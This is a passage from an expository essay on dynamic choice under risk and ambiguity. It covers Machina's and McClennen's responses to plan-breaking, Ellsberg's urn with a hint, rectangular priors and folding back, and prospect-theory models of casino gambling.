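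After tails in the small coin-toss tree, the agent therefore compares 1.39 for the draw with 1.25 for the sure million, instead of 0.89 with 1. It now prefers the draw, as it planned. The same holds for any V, because the agent ranks its later options as it ranked its plans. Machina therefore concludes that dynamic consistency places no restriction on preferences between gambles. For an expected-utility maximiser, R adds the same amount to every option, so the rule does not change its choices.

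The recursive agent works in the opposite direction, deriving its earlier preferences from its later ones.

Machina compares a past risk to consumption to explain why it should matter. Lotito quotes him as saying that such a risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it is still relevant. Someone who had curry for lunch may want fish for dinner, though they would have wanted curry if they had skipped lunch. Nobody would accuse them of changing their mind, or tell them to choose dinner as if they had not eaten lunch.

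The comparison shows that a past event can still affect what it is reasonable to want. But lunch leaves a person full, or tired of curry, while the outcome of a draw may have no such lasting effect. In the mother's case there is at least a relevant fact about the past, since Benjamin did have an even chance. It is harder to say what similar fact should influence someone in Raiffa's tree who could have won a fixed prize and didn't.

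The rule also makes an agent harder to predict in a game. Other players usually predict a late move by treating the rest of the game as a separate problem and working backwards from its end. Dekel and colleagues show by example that this can fail with Machina's agent, because its late moves also depend on parts of the game that can no longer be reached.

### McClennen's resolute choice

McClennen reaches the same behaviour with a different argument. He distinguishes three questions an agent can ask partway through a decision tree: which option seems best now, which one continues the plan it judged best at the start, and which one it would choose if the rest of the tree were a new problem with no history. Dynamic consistency requires the first two answers to agree. Consequentialism, which McClennen calls separability, requires the first and third to agree. A resolute agent gives up separability,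 while accepting that it would have chosen differently in a new problem.

Lotito illustrates this with an example of McClennen's that uses gambles devised by Kahneman and Tversky. At the first square, an agent can take a gamble with a 34% chance of $2,401 and a 66% chance of $1. Or it can enter a draw with a 66% chance of paying nothing and a 34% chance of letting the agent choose between $2,400 for sure and a 33/34 chance of $2,500.

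If utility equals dollars, the weighting function r(p) = p/(2 − p) from the previous case produces the preferences McClennen needs. At the later choice, the agent values the sure money at 2,400 and the gamble at about 2,357. At the outset, the agent ranks the three courses differently.

| Course | Overall odds | Value at the outset | Agent that follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter, then gamble | 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing | 494.0 | Resolute |
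| Do not enter | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 | 492.6 | Sophisticated |
| Enter, then take the sure money | 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing | 491.6 | Naive |

The naive agent enters because it intends to gamble, then takes the sure money. It ends up with the same odds as if it had stayed out, but a dollar less in each case. The sophisticated agent avoids this by staying out. Only the resolute agent follows the plan that all three liked best.

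McClennen justifies resolute choice on practical grounds, arguing that an agent that can carry out its best plan does better by its own standards than one that cannot. Machina's defence is different because the mother in his example has no wish to toss again, since she already takes Benjamin's earlier chance into account. A resolute agent may be tempted by the sure money and still keep to its plan, because keeping plans leaves it better off.

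But only the agent at the outset judges that keeping the plan is better. Suppose the same draw decides both gambles in the example. If the draw goes well, the resolute agent holds a gamble it values at 2,357, when staying out would have given it $2,401. If the draw goes badly, the agent has nothing instead of $1. Either way, the later self would have preferred the sophisticated choice. So McClennen cannot use this example to show that earlier and later selves both gain from resolution.

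His argument works better when the alternative is to pay for a binding contract. The resolute agent gets the same gamble as the agent that pays, but keeps the fee, so every later self is better off however the gamble turns out.

### How later selves might cooperate

Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, treats the agent as a series of selves, each controlling only the next move. Sophisticated choice results when the selves do not cooperate and each responds to what the later ones will do. Jaffray thinks they might manage to cooperate because they share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. He admits that whether they would is a fundamental problem for resolute choice, and he assumes some willingness to cooperate in order to see what resolute choice could achieve.

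If the first self dictated every choice, it would again have to compare every plan in advance, and a tree with twenty separate yes-or-no choices has more than a million plans. Jaffray instead proposes that the selves avoid *dominated* plans, a goal they could all accept. A plan is dominated if another available plan leaves the agent at least as well off whatever happens, and better off in at least one case. For example, buying a contract to keep a plan is dominated by keeping the same plan for free.

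The least demanding form of cooperation is what Jaffray calls justifiable choice. Each self promises to make only moves that belong to at least one undominated plan, and otherwise chooses as it likes. This is enough to prevent money pumps, and the agent will never pay to avoid information.

Justifiable choice is not enough to make the agent keep its best plan. In the small coin-toss tree, suppose the agent can sign a contract to take the draw after tails, which lowers every outcome's utility by 0.01. Signing would give it a prospect worth about 1.38. Justifiable choice rules out the contract but does not make the later self take the draw. The agent foresees this and accepts the side offer, worth 1.28. It avoids a dominated plan but does worse by its initial standards than if it had signed.

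Separate promises can also fail to achieve the shared goal. Jaffray gives an example in which each self makes a move from an undominated plan, but the moves come from different plans. Together they form a plan that gives a worse outcome than another plan whatever happens.

His remedy is to have the selves choose between whole plans. The agent tries various sets of probabilities for the possible events and finds the plan with the highest expected gain under each. If every probability is positive, none of these plans is dominated. The selves then choose in reverse order, starting from the end of the tree. Each self uses the agent's real preferences to choose among the plans still under consideration, and later selves must follow their part of the plan it picks. A later self may therefore have to give up a continuation it had provisionally chosen. The procedure avoids comparing every possible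 plan, but it still works only if the later selves obey.

### Why a later self should comply

A later self could reasonably ask why an earlier preference should outweigh its current one. Johanna Thoma begins her answer, in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), with the idea that an agent is instrumentally rational if it takes good means to its ends. She asks whether those ends include the gambles themselves or only their outcomes.

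Suppose the agent's ends include the gambles themselves. On one view, the agent should act at each moment on its preference between the gambles still open, so it does nothing wrong if it takes the million after tails. On a second view, it should act on its preference between the gambles open at the start, so it should keep to the draw. Thoma thinks Machina holds something like the second view. Each view supports only one of the two requirements that Hammond's argument combines, so neither gives the agent a reason to adopt expected utility in order to satisfy both.

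If an agent values only outcomes as ends, paying for a contract is plainly a mistake, because it could have had the same results without the fee. But it then also has less reason to follow its preferences between gambles. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster who cares only about how many cookies it eats, and must decide whether to give up 40 cookies for an even chance of 100. Neither choice obviously serves its desire for cookies better, so either seems reasonable. An agent that prefers the million after tails may therefore take the draw anyway without being irrational, and so avoid the loss without changing its preferences.

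Thoma contrasts this with temptation, where the agent's ranking of the outcomes themselves has changed. A person who now wants a drink more than a clear head would act against their present ends by refusing it. After the coin lands tails, the agent still ranks every amount of money as before.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld defends the sophisticated agent by denying that it ever had the option of keeping its plan for free. One could make a similar defense against Gustafsson's trader. Thoma replies that this assumes the agent must be sophisticated. If only outcomes are ends, nothing requires the agent to follow its latest preference between gambles.

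Thoma's argument shows that keeping a plan can be rational, but not that the agent should keep it. If preferences between gambles have as little authority as she argues, the agent's original preference for the draw has no more authority than its later preference for the million. She accepts that the agent could also avoid the loss by refusing to pay for the contract and then abandoning its plan. McClennen needs a further argument to show that carrying out the plan would be better.

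The mother has a more direct reason to keep her plan. Bradley and Stefánsson consider a version with three possible recipients. Tossing a coin between two of them wastes a little of the good, while giving it to the third wastes none. After the toss, someone who ignores the past would give the good to the third person anyway, and if they foresee this, they won't toss the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, since people use coins successfully all the time. They argue that the toss benefits both people by giving each a chance, however the coin lands, and that abandoning the result would destroy this benefit.

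A later act can destroy the benefit of an earlier coin toss, because whether the toss was fair depends partly on what happens after it. If the decision-maker was always going to give the good to the third person, the other two never had a real chance. The mother need not defer to her earlier self, because she still wants to treat her children fairly and does so by keeping to the result.

Bradley and Stefánsson mention another possible explanation, suggested by Ittay Nissan-Rozen, that once the coin has landed, the winner owns the good and the loser has no claim to it. They regard this as compatible with their own explanation. But if ownership explains the whole case, the mother may be respecting Abigail's property rather than taking a past risk into account.

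### How far back to count

Machina's rule needs a starting point, and which one we choose can change what the agent does. With no history, the agent with r(p) = p² takes a sure $1 million over a two-in-three chance of $5 million. Now suppose it has just lost a raffle that gave it a probability q of winning $5 million, and that it would not have faced this choice if it had won.

If the agent counts the raffle, the sure million is worth 1 + q² and the draw is worth 2 × ((2 + q)/3)², so the draw is worth more whenever q is above one in seven. An agent that has just lost a one-in-five raffle will take the draw, while an agent with the same tastes and no raffle ticket will take the money. If losing last month's raffle also counts, the agent has to remember past raffles for a very long time.

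One reply is that past risks, like past meals, may gradually matter less, without an exact date at which they stop mattering. As Wakker notes, Machina treats today's preference as an update of yesterday's. The agent can then carry that preference forward without reviewing its entire history each time. But some of that history must still have shaped the preference, and two people's preferences may differ because of risks that neither now faces.

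McClennen can start counting past risks from when the agent adopted its plan, which is a clearer starting point. An agent that bought a raffle ticket without planning for today's choice has no plan to keep. The drawback is that the agent's choice now depends on whether it made a plan, even when the options and the past risks are the same. An expected-utility maximiser avoids this problem because past risks don't affect its choices, wherever it starts counting.

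### Redescribing the outcomes

In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, the philosopher John Broome defends expected utility by describing outcomes more fully. "Benjamin gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Benjamin gets the treat because his mother picked him" are different outcomes, and the mother may reasonably prefer the first.

The parent becomes an expected-utility maximiser if each outcome includes the chances that produced it and has a utility of p(1 − p) whichever child gets the treat, where p is one child's chance of getting it. The expected utility of the procedure is then p × p(1 − p) + (1 − p) × p(1 − p), which equals p(1 − p). She makes the same choices as before. She also satisfies consequentialism in a formal sense, because the outcomes after heads now differ depending on whether she sticks to the result of the toss.

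As with the Allais prizes, the problem is that redescribing the outcomes can make any preferences fit expected utility. One can always label each outcome with the gamble it came from and set its utility equal to the value of that gamble. Broome responds by distinguishing two outcomes only when it would be rational to prefer one to the other, which seems right for fairness.

Thoma adds that redescribing the outcomes helps expected utility only if there is already some reason to require the sure-thing principle. Hammond's theorem cannot easily provide that reason here, because it covers every decision tree that could be constructed from the outcomes, including an impossible one in which the mother hands over "the treat after a fair toss" without tossing anything. Once the outcomes are redescribed, the mother's preferences fit the expected utility formula, but Hammond's argument no longer shows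 that they have to.

Bradley and Stefánsson think it is rational for the mother to value the chances, whether we redescribe the outcomes or say that she violates the usual axioms, and they see no need to choose between the two. Thoma is less happy about letting an agent value chances in themselves. She argues that once an agent may do so, instrumental rationality alone cannot require it to prefer a higher chance of a good outcome to a lower one.

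### Whether the mother helps the Allais chooser

Even if the mother is right to count the past, an Allais chooser may not be. The mother has a reason to care about how she treated Benjamin, and the branch that did not occur gave him a chance. The Allais chooser has only its own prospects to consider, so once the draw has ruled out the fixed prize, ignoring that prize cannot be unfair to anyone.

Bradley and Stefánsson argue that people with the usual reasons for Allais preferences should plan to take the certain million in both of Raiffa's trees. Someone who takes the million in the first choice to avoid risk, or to avoid regretting a loss, can avoid both by taking it at the choice point in either tree, regardless of the fixed prize they failed to get. In the one-step version of the second choice, they cannot avoid the risk and may still prefer the gamble.

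This person keeps their plan by giving up reduction, because the timing of the draw affects which gamble they prefer. The mother gives up consequentialism instead, at least if we describe her outcomes by who gets the treat. So she is not a precedent for an Allais chooser that refuses a gamble in one tree and takes the same gamble in the other.

The mother likes to toss a coin when she is indifferent, but Doody points out in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* that a risk-averse agent with a strictly convex weighting function will often value a toss between two equally good options below choosing one outright. The agent with r(p) = p² did so in the previous case, where the options were the sure sum S and the even chance of $5 million.

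An Allais chooser could reply that it cares about the overall spread of results and assesses that spread once, at the outset. This position is consistent, and with Machina's rule it will keep the agent to its plan. But it has to be defended as an attitude to risk, because fairness to Benjamin doesn't support it.

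## The urn bettor who is given a hint

The agents in the previous cases knew the chances of every draw and toss. Ellsberg's urn raises the same problem for an agent that does not know all of them. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. An organiser draws one ball and tells the bettor whether it is yellow. The bettor wins if it is yellow. Otherwise she bets on red or black, and wins if the ball is that colour.

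Planning to say "black" amounts to a bet on "black or yellow", and planning to say "red" amounts to a bet on "red or yellow". If the prize has utility 1 and the bettor judges each plan by its worst case over the possible mixes, the first bet is worth 2/3 and the second 1/3, as before, so she plans to say "black".

The organiser then announces that the ball is not yellow. The bettor applies Bayes' rule to each possible mix by removing the yellow balls and recalculating the shares of the others. If the urn holds n black balls, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + n), which lies between 1/3 and 1. The chance of black is n/(30 + n), which lies between 0 and 2/3. Her worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 on red and 0 on black, so she drops her plan and bets on red.

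Before the announcement, the mix of black and yellow balls did not affect her chance of winning, because both colours won and fewer black balls meant more yellow ones. Once she knows that the ball is not yellow, she can win only if it is black, so her chance is lower if there are fewer black balls.

A naive bettor can lose money this way. Suppose the prize is $100, utility equals dollars, and she starts with a ticket marked "red". Before the announcement she will pay up to $33 to exchange it for one marked "black". After hearing "not yellow" she will pay up to $33 to change back. Whatever the colour of the ball, she receives what her original ticket would have paid, minus one or two exchange fees.

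A sophisticated bettor foresees that she will say "red", so she values the game at 1/3 from the start. She would pay up to $33 for a contract that fixed her bet on black, or to avoid hearing the hint. Marciano Siniscalchi has analyzed this kind of choice for ambiguity-averse agents, calling it consistent planning.

### What the bettor can learn from the hint

Perhaps she updated badly. If the urn has no yellow balls, the organiser always says "not yellow", but if it has 60, he says it only a third of the time. The announcement is therefore some evidence that the urn contains many black balls. The bettor ignored this evidence by keeping every mix under consideration, a method called full Bayesian updating.

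Under maximum-likelihood updating, she would keep only the mix with 60 black balls, which made the announcement most likely. A bet on black would then be worth 2/3 and a bet on red 1/3, so she would keep her plan. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2015) describes a range of methods between these two. The agent discards a mix if the announcement's probability under that mix is less than some fraction of its highest probability under any mix. In this game, the bettor keeps her plan if the fraction is above one half, because she then discards every mix with 15 or fewer black balls.

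But learning more about the urn does not always solve the problem. Suppose yellow now loses. Planning "red" is then worth 1/3 and planning "black" is worth 0, so she plans to bet on red.

| | Plan | Choice after "not yellow", full updating | Choice after "not yellow", maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow wins | black | red | black |
| Yellow loses | red | red | black |

Each method keeps the plan for one game and breaks the plan for the other. Any method that ignores what yellow would have paid must lead to the same choice in both games, because the games are identical after the announcement. This is the same argument as for Raiffa's tree, with the prize for yellow replacing the fixed prize.

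A bettor who doesn't judge by worst cases can also change her plan. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, consider a bettor who treats all mixes as equally likely but dislikes it when her expected winnings vary from one mix to another. For each mix, she takes the logarithm of one plus her expected winnings, then averages the results. With a $100 prize, she values planning "black" at 4.21 and planning "red" at 4.17, but after the hint "not yellow", she values black at 3.69 and red at 3.98.

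In that calculation, she still treats all mixes as equally likely after the announcement. If she gives more weight to the mixes that made the announcement likely, black rises to about 3.84 and red falls to about 3.89. The gap is smaller, but she still switches.

### Making the beliefs fit the hint

A different remedy is to change the beliefs she starts with. In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) found that an agent that judges by worst cases can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism only if its set of probabilities, or priors, is *rectangular*.

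Two numbers describe each mix. The first, t, is the chance that the bettor learns at the first step that the ball is not yellow. The second, s, is the chance that the ball is red if it is not yellow, which matters at the second step. Each number can lie anywhere between 1/3 and 1, but their product is the overall chance of red, so ts = 1/3 for every possible mix. If t is 1, for example, s must be 1/3.

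A set of priors is rectangular if it contains every combination of a first-step probability from one prior with second-step probabilities from any others. On a graph of s against t, the possible mixes form a curve. To make her set rectangular, the bettor must add every other point in the square around it, including t = 1 with s = 1, which describes an urn with 90 red balls.

| Bet | Worst case over the possible mixes | Worst case over the enlarged set |
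|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

With the enlarged set, she plans to bet on red. After the hint "not yellow", red is worth 1/3 and black 0, as before, so she keeps to her plan.

This works because the worst case for a whole plan now combines the worst cases at each step. If yellow wins, the value of a plan is the lowest value, over all t, of

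t × (worst-case value after "not yellow") + (1 − t) × 1.

With the enlarged set, a plan that is better after "not yellow" and no worse after "yellow" can't be worse at the outset. This could happen with the original mixes, because an urn that was bad for black at the second step made yellow more likely at the first. Epstein and Schneider proved that agents who judge by worst cases at every point are dynamically consistent exactly when their set of priors is rectangular and they apply Bayes' rule to each prior. Kovach adds that full, partial and maximum-likelihood updating give the same result in this case. In the enlarged set, the bettor can infer nothing about red and black from the probability of the announcement.

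A serious drawback is that the value she gives a bet on "black or yellow" falls from 2/3 to 0, although she knows that 60 of the 90 balls win it. She therefore prefers a bet on red, now worth 1/9 to her, although she knows that only 30 balls win that one.

*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) obtains this preference in a version where each prior is the opinion of an expert advising a government on climate policy. The government follows the experts if they all agree, and otherwise chooses the policy with the best worst-case forecast. To stop the government from regretting its choices, the paper adds experts who combine one member's opinion about the first step with other members' opinions about the second. The original experts all prefer the policy with the known two-thirds chance of success, but the enlarged panel disagrees about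 it, and the government then chooses the policy that originally had a known one-third chance.

Bastianello and colleagues think this is a reasonable response to the uncertainty the hint introduces. They also quote an objection from Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, who see nothing wrong with a bettor who switches to red because she finds it less ambiguous than black. In their view, dynamic consistency is compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity doesn't affect. The objection is persuasive for the urn, because the bettor knows how many balls are red, and learning that she will receive a hint doesn't make her any less certain of that number.

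A smaller enlargement would not help. The chance of red, ts, can equal 1/3 for every combination of t and s only if t and s each have a single value. So the bettor can have a rectangular set and respect the known number of red balls only if she acts as though she also knew how many are black and how many are yellow, in which case she would no longer be ambiguity-averse about this urn.

Rectangularity also depends on which hint she expects. Suppose the organiser will instead tell her whether the ball is red. The first-step probability is fixed at 1/3, and if the ball is not red, the chance of black can be anything from 0 to 1. The original mixes already include every combination of these probabilities, so she does not need to add any. A ticket for "black or yellow" that she cannot exchange is therefore still worth 2/3 to her if she expects this hint, but it is worth nothing to her if she expects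 the other.

Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency "may be limiting", but point out that without it we need a further account of how an agent's earlier and later selves resolve their conflicts. They also show that any beliefs about each next step, however ambiguous, generate exactly one rectangular set. An investor who thinks one period at a time might well have such beliefs. The urn is awkward because the only thing the bettor knows for certain, the number of red balls, concerns the final result rather than either step.

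### Beliefs that depend on the plan

The bettor could keep her original priors and let her plan influence how she updates them. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) propose in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* that an agent apply Bayes' rule to only some of its priors. Which priors it updates depends on its preferences, what it has learned and the choice it faces.

If yellow wins, for example, the bettor could update only the mixes with at least 30 black balls. After "not yellow", black would be worth 1/2 and red 1/3, so she would bet on black as planned. If yellow loses, she could update only the mixes with at most 30 black balls. Red would then be worth 1/2 and black 0, so she would bet on red as planned. Both cut-offs also work if she may split her stake between the two colours.

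As Savochkin and colleagues explain, Hanany and Klibanoff require less than full dynamic consistency. The option that was best at first must remain best among those still available, but the agent may change how it ranks the others. This lets the agent keep judging options by their worst cases after the hint. An agent that preserved its whole original ranking, as Machina's does, would usually have to stop judging options this way. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gives algorithms for the updating.

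The bettor keeps her plan and still values "black or yellow" at 2/3. But the mixes she takes seriously after the hint now depend on what yellow would have paid, even though that prize is not evidence about what the urn contains. This matters less if the set of priors only describes her choices. But then she is a resolute agent, or one of Machina's, and needs the same defence as they do for letting a prize she can no longer win affect what she does.

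### An objection to ambiguity aversion itself

In 2009 Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein used such difficulties to criticise the whole literature on ambiguity aversion. Savochkin and colleagues summarise their claim as a tension between ambiguity and several natural requirements on choice over time. The criticism has force in the urn example, where a naive bettor pays to return to the ticket she started with and a sophisticated one would pay not to learn something relevant to her bet. A bettor can avoid both problems only by ignoring known odds or by letting a prize she can no longer win affect her choice.

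Siniscalchi replied that a theorist can have any two of three things: consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and complete freedom in describing attitudes to ambiguity. Full Bayesian updating gives up dynamic consistency, Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism, and Epstein and Schneider restrict the beliefs an agent may have. Siniscalchi added that the theorist "can have a little bit of each".

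This is a good answer to the charge that economists cannot use these models, but a weaker one to the charge that ambiguity aversion is irrational, since an expected-utility maximiser can satisfy both dynamic requirements. A defender of the bettor has to add that expected-utility maximisation has a drawback too, because the maximiser must choose as though it had a definite probability for black when it has no evidence for one.

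Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, makes the bolder reply that there is no conflict. A plan covers the situations the agent expects might arise. A test of dynamic consistency should therefore compare the plan with the agent's preferences in those situations, rather than in a theorist's decision tree.

Suppose the bettor thinks the organiser may say nothing. If he is silent, she will still prefer black, but if he says "not yellow", she will prefer red. Hill's version of dynamic consistency requires her to prefer an option at the outset if she would prefer it in every situation she expects. Neither colour meets that condition, so she can prefer black at the outset without violating the requirement.

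Hill's example involves an investor awaiting the results of a drug trial, but the same numbers apply to the urn. The probability of silence is 2/3, the probability of "yellow" is between 1/12 and 1/6, and "not yellow" accounts for the rest. Betting on black in every case is worth 19/36, or about 0.53, and betting on red in every case is worth 7/18, or about 0.39. The bettor has Ellsberg's preferences but breaks neither dynamic requirement. If she can make her bet depend on what she hears, she does better by planning black after silence and red after "not yellow". This plan is worth 11/18, or about 0.61, and she will carry it out.

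In the original game, however, she knows that the hint is coming. Hill proves that a dynamically consistent agent who expects to learn exactly whether the ball is yellow must have a rectangular set of priors. He concludes that if she has Ellsberg's preferences and is dynamically consistent, she cannot be expecting this hint. A critic who includes the hint in the decision tree therefore misdescribes her situation as she sees it. An economist or adviser should check which tree a client has in mind before calling the client inconsistent.

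Hill is right that Ellsberg's preferences alone do not prove inconsistency. But the organiser can announce the rules. If the bettor believes him, Hill's result requires her to adopt rectangular beliefs, so she must either abandon the known chance of red or act as though she knew the mix. Hill thinks it natural for an agent's beliefs to change when it finds out what information it will receive, since its present beliefs should fit the ones it expects to have. That is harder to accept here, because the bettor has counted the red balls and the promise of a hint does not change how many there are.

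### Valuing a tree from its end

A recursive bettor reaches the same valuations as the one with rectangular beliefs, but she does not have to imagine an urn with 90 red balls. She starts at the end of the tree, where in the worst case black is worth 0 and red is worth 1/3. She then assumes the worst case for the first step, that no ball is yellow. Planning "black" is therefore worth 0 and planning "red" is worth 1/3. She finds the worst case for each step without checking whether a single urn could be the worst for both.

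Economists call this method folding back. It makes long problems much easier to solve, because the agent can settle each later choice without looking at the rest of the tree.

In the Allais tree with a fixed prize of $1 million, the recursive agent with r(p) = p² values the plan to gamble at 1.0079 and keeps to it, but values the same overall chances at 0.9901 if they come in a single draw. If utility is linear between $0 and $1 million and between $1 million and $5 million, the agent would accept about $1,032,000 in place of the two-step gamble but only about $990,000 in place of the single draw.

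The difference comes from how much weight the agent gives to winning nothing, which has a 1% chance in both versions. In a single draw, the agent gives that outcome a weight of 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. In two steps, it first gives the branch containing the gamble a weight of 0.11², or 0.0121, because it values that branch above the fixed prize. Within the branch, it gives winning nothing a weight of 1 − (10/11)², so the outcome's weight in the whole plan is about 0.2%.

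Splitting a draw can also have the opposite effect. In the small coin-toss tree, the plan to toss and then draw leaves a one-in-six chance of winning nothing. The agent gives this result a weight of about 31% when it evaluates the plan in one step but 42% in two steps, because it then treats the entire tails branch as the bad result of the toss. The agent would pay to have one draw split into two steps and the other merged into one.

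Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, show that this sensitivity to order is unavoidable. Suppose two trees give the same result in every state of the world, but the agent learns the facts in a different order. If it folds back both trees and always values them equally, its preferences must essentially fit expected utility. To the recursive bettor, "black or yellow" is worth 0 if she first learns whether the ball is yellow, but 2/3 if she first learns whether it is red. Sarin and Wakker accept that people may have psychological reasons to care about when they learn something, even if they cannot act on it. Such reasons might explain why someone prefers to hear results all at once, but they hardly explain why a two-thirds chance should be worth 0.

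Sarin and Wakker then ask which theories an agent can apply both to the separate steps and to the tree as a whole, a requirement they call *sequential consistency*. If the agent uses a risk-weighted rule at each step, for example, some risk-weighted rule should also give the right value for every complete plan considered as a single choice. The weights may differ between the two calculations, but the rules must come from the same family. The answers vary considerably between families.

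| Family of rules | Steps at which the agent may depart from expected utility |
|---|---|
| Worst case over a set of priors | all steps |
| Risk-weighted utility | the last step only |
| Rules that satisfy betweenness | the first step only |
| Weighted utility | none |

Weighted utility, the most restricted family here, multiplies each outcome's probability by a weight that depends on how good the outcome is, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

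Risk-weighted utility is hard to combine with folding back because it weights each outcome by its rank among all the outcomes of the plan. Folding back requires the agent to compare options on one branch without considering the prizes on the other, but changing those prizes can alter the ranks, and so the weights, on both branches. Sarin and Wakker prove that the comparisons stay the same only if the agent uses ordinary probabilities at the first step.

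In their example, the agent has an even chance of reaching either of two branches, and each branch leads to a further gamble with two results. Within each branch, the agent gives the better result a weight of 0.4 and the worse result 0.6. It gives each branch a weight of one half, so in the whole plan each better result has a weight of 0.2 and each worse result 0.3, regardless of how the prizes on one branch compare with those on the other. This agent is cautious about the later gambles but neutral about which branch it reaches. An agent that squares probabilities at both steps fails the test in trees of this shape.

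An agent that fails this requirement still keeps its plans, because folding back already prevents it from abandoning them. Sarin and Wakker's reason for the requirement is that someone who finds the principles behind a theory convincing should not break them when choosing a whole plan. An agent that isn't committed to a particular theory can ignore this reason. If it asks only for a complete and continuous ranking that favours better prizes, any way of folding back is acceptable.

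Worst-case rules pass at every step only because Sarin and Wakker multiply together every combination of the probabilities at different points in the tree. Epstein and Schneider later called this enlargement rectangular, and it means the agent may still have to disregard odds it knows. Sarin and Wakker suggest that an agent may follow the dynamic principles in some trees and not in others. Wakker's own view is stricter, and Hill quotes him as writing in 1999 that he personally found all the principles that lead to expected utility "normatively imperative".

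Later work has extended the question to other models of ambiguity. Siniscalchi (2011) built a recursive model that satisfies both dynamic requirements. It starts from one reference probability and adjusts for ambiguity at each step. The smooth model instead averages over possible mixes. Savochkin and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, it can satisfy both requirements in a two-step tree only if one of the steps involves no ambiguity, or if the agent's aversion to ambiguity does not change when every prize rises by the same amount of utility. In the second case, the agent's beliefs must also meet a condition that resembles rectangularity.

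## Gamblers and experimental subjects who planned to stop

A theorist can make an agent in a model keep its plan by restricting its beliefs or by having it evaluate each decision tree backward from the end. Theorists can't impose these conditions on real people, many of whom make plans about risk and later drop them. For example, a casino visitor may plan to leave after a small loss but still be at the table hours later, trying to win the money back.

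Nicholas Barberis modelled this visitor in *A Model of Casino Gambling* (2012). The visitor follows prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992.

### A casino visitor who follows prospect theory

In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as the money they walked in with. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Each further dollar matters a little less in both directions, which makes people cautious when they are ahead and willing to gamble when they are behind. A common formula for the value of an outcome x is

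v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses,

where λ measures loss aversion.

People also weight probabilities. The 1992 version applies a weighting function to the chance of gaining at least a given amount, much as risk-weighted utility does, and separately to the chance of losing at least a given amount. But the function isn't convex like p². It exaggerates small probabilities and understates large ones, so unlikely big wins and unlikely big losses both count for more than they should. The usual form is

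w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ).

Suppose α = 0.95, λ = 1.5 and δ = 0.5, and the casino offers even chances of winning or losing $10. If we count money in units of $10, winning one bet has value 1 and losing it has value −1.5. An even chance gets a weight of only 0.354, so a single bet is worth 0.354 − 0.531, or about −0.18, and the visitor turns it down.

In Barberis's casino, the visitor can play up to five rounds and leave whenever he likes. With these numbers, his best plan is to bet once and then continue only while he is ahead. Out of 32 equally likely cases, he loses $10 in 16, breaks even in 10, and wins $10 in two, $30 in three and $50 in one. The plan has an expected gain of zero, like the single bet, but its results are positively skewed, with common small losses and rare large gains. The visitor gives the $50 prize a weight of 0.131, more than four times its probability.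 This gives the plan a value of 0.34, so he enters the casino.

Once he is inside, the weights change.

| Position | Value of leaving | Value of staying | Plan | What a naive visitor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 ahead after three wins | 2.84 | 2.73 | stay | leaves |
| $10 behind after one loss | −1.50 | at least −1.02 | leave | stays |
| $40 behind after four losses | −5.60 | −5.20 | have left already | stays |

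After three wins, the visitor needs two more to reach $50. The chance of that is now one in four, and he gives it a weight of 0.27, so he barely overweights it. His caution about gains now outweighs the appeal of the prize, and he leaves. If he loses the first bet instead, one more round would either bring him back to even or put him $20 down. At the outset, he slightly overweighted the one-in-four chance of being $20 down after two bets. Now that chance is one in two and he underweights it, so he plays on. With these numbers, he never leaves while behind before the five rounds are over.

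The naive visitor planned to stop after a small loss and keep gambling while he was winning, which economists call a *loss-exit* strategy. He does the reverse, called *gain-exit*, stopping early when he is ahead and gambling on when he is behind. The cause is the same as in the two-step Allais choice, where the agent also applied its weighting function to a different probability after the draw.

A sophisticated visitor stays out because he foresees that he would leave after one bet. He would leave after a win, and also after a loss, since losing again would start him trying to win his money back. Going in would amount to the single bet he has already turned down. If he could bind himself to the plan, he would go in. The model therefore predicts that people with identical tastes will gamble differently, depending on whether they foresee the change of mind and whether they can commit to the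 plan.

These numbers are one example. Barberis had no general formula for the best plan, so he computed the value of every strategy for more than 8,000 combinations of parameters. Ebert and Strack (2015), in *Until the Bitter End*, summarise his results as showing that naive gamblers typically planned to stop if they lost but ended up stopping when they won.

### The gambler who never stops

Ebert and Strack removed the five-round limit and let the gambler's wealth move continuously, like a share price. They proved that a naive follower of prospect theory then never stops, even if he loses money on average.

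The proof begins with a single small, fair gamble that offers a 5% chance of winning 95 cents and a 95% chance of losing 5 cents. With the weighting functions that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the 5% chance gets a weight of 0.132 and the 95% chance a weight of 0.850. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains and we ignore the value function's slight curvature over such small sums, the possible win adds 12.5 cents and the possible loss subtracts 9.6, so the gambler accepts. He would also accept a slightly worse version that loses money on average.

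Ebert and Strack showed that some gamble of this kind tempts him at every level of wealth, and that it can be as small as we like. They need two conditions. Loss aversion has to be finite, and the weighting has to be strong enough to overcome it. In symbols, there must be some probability p with

w⁺(p) > λp/(1 − p + λp) and w⁻(1 − p) < (1 − p)/(1 − p + λp),

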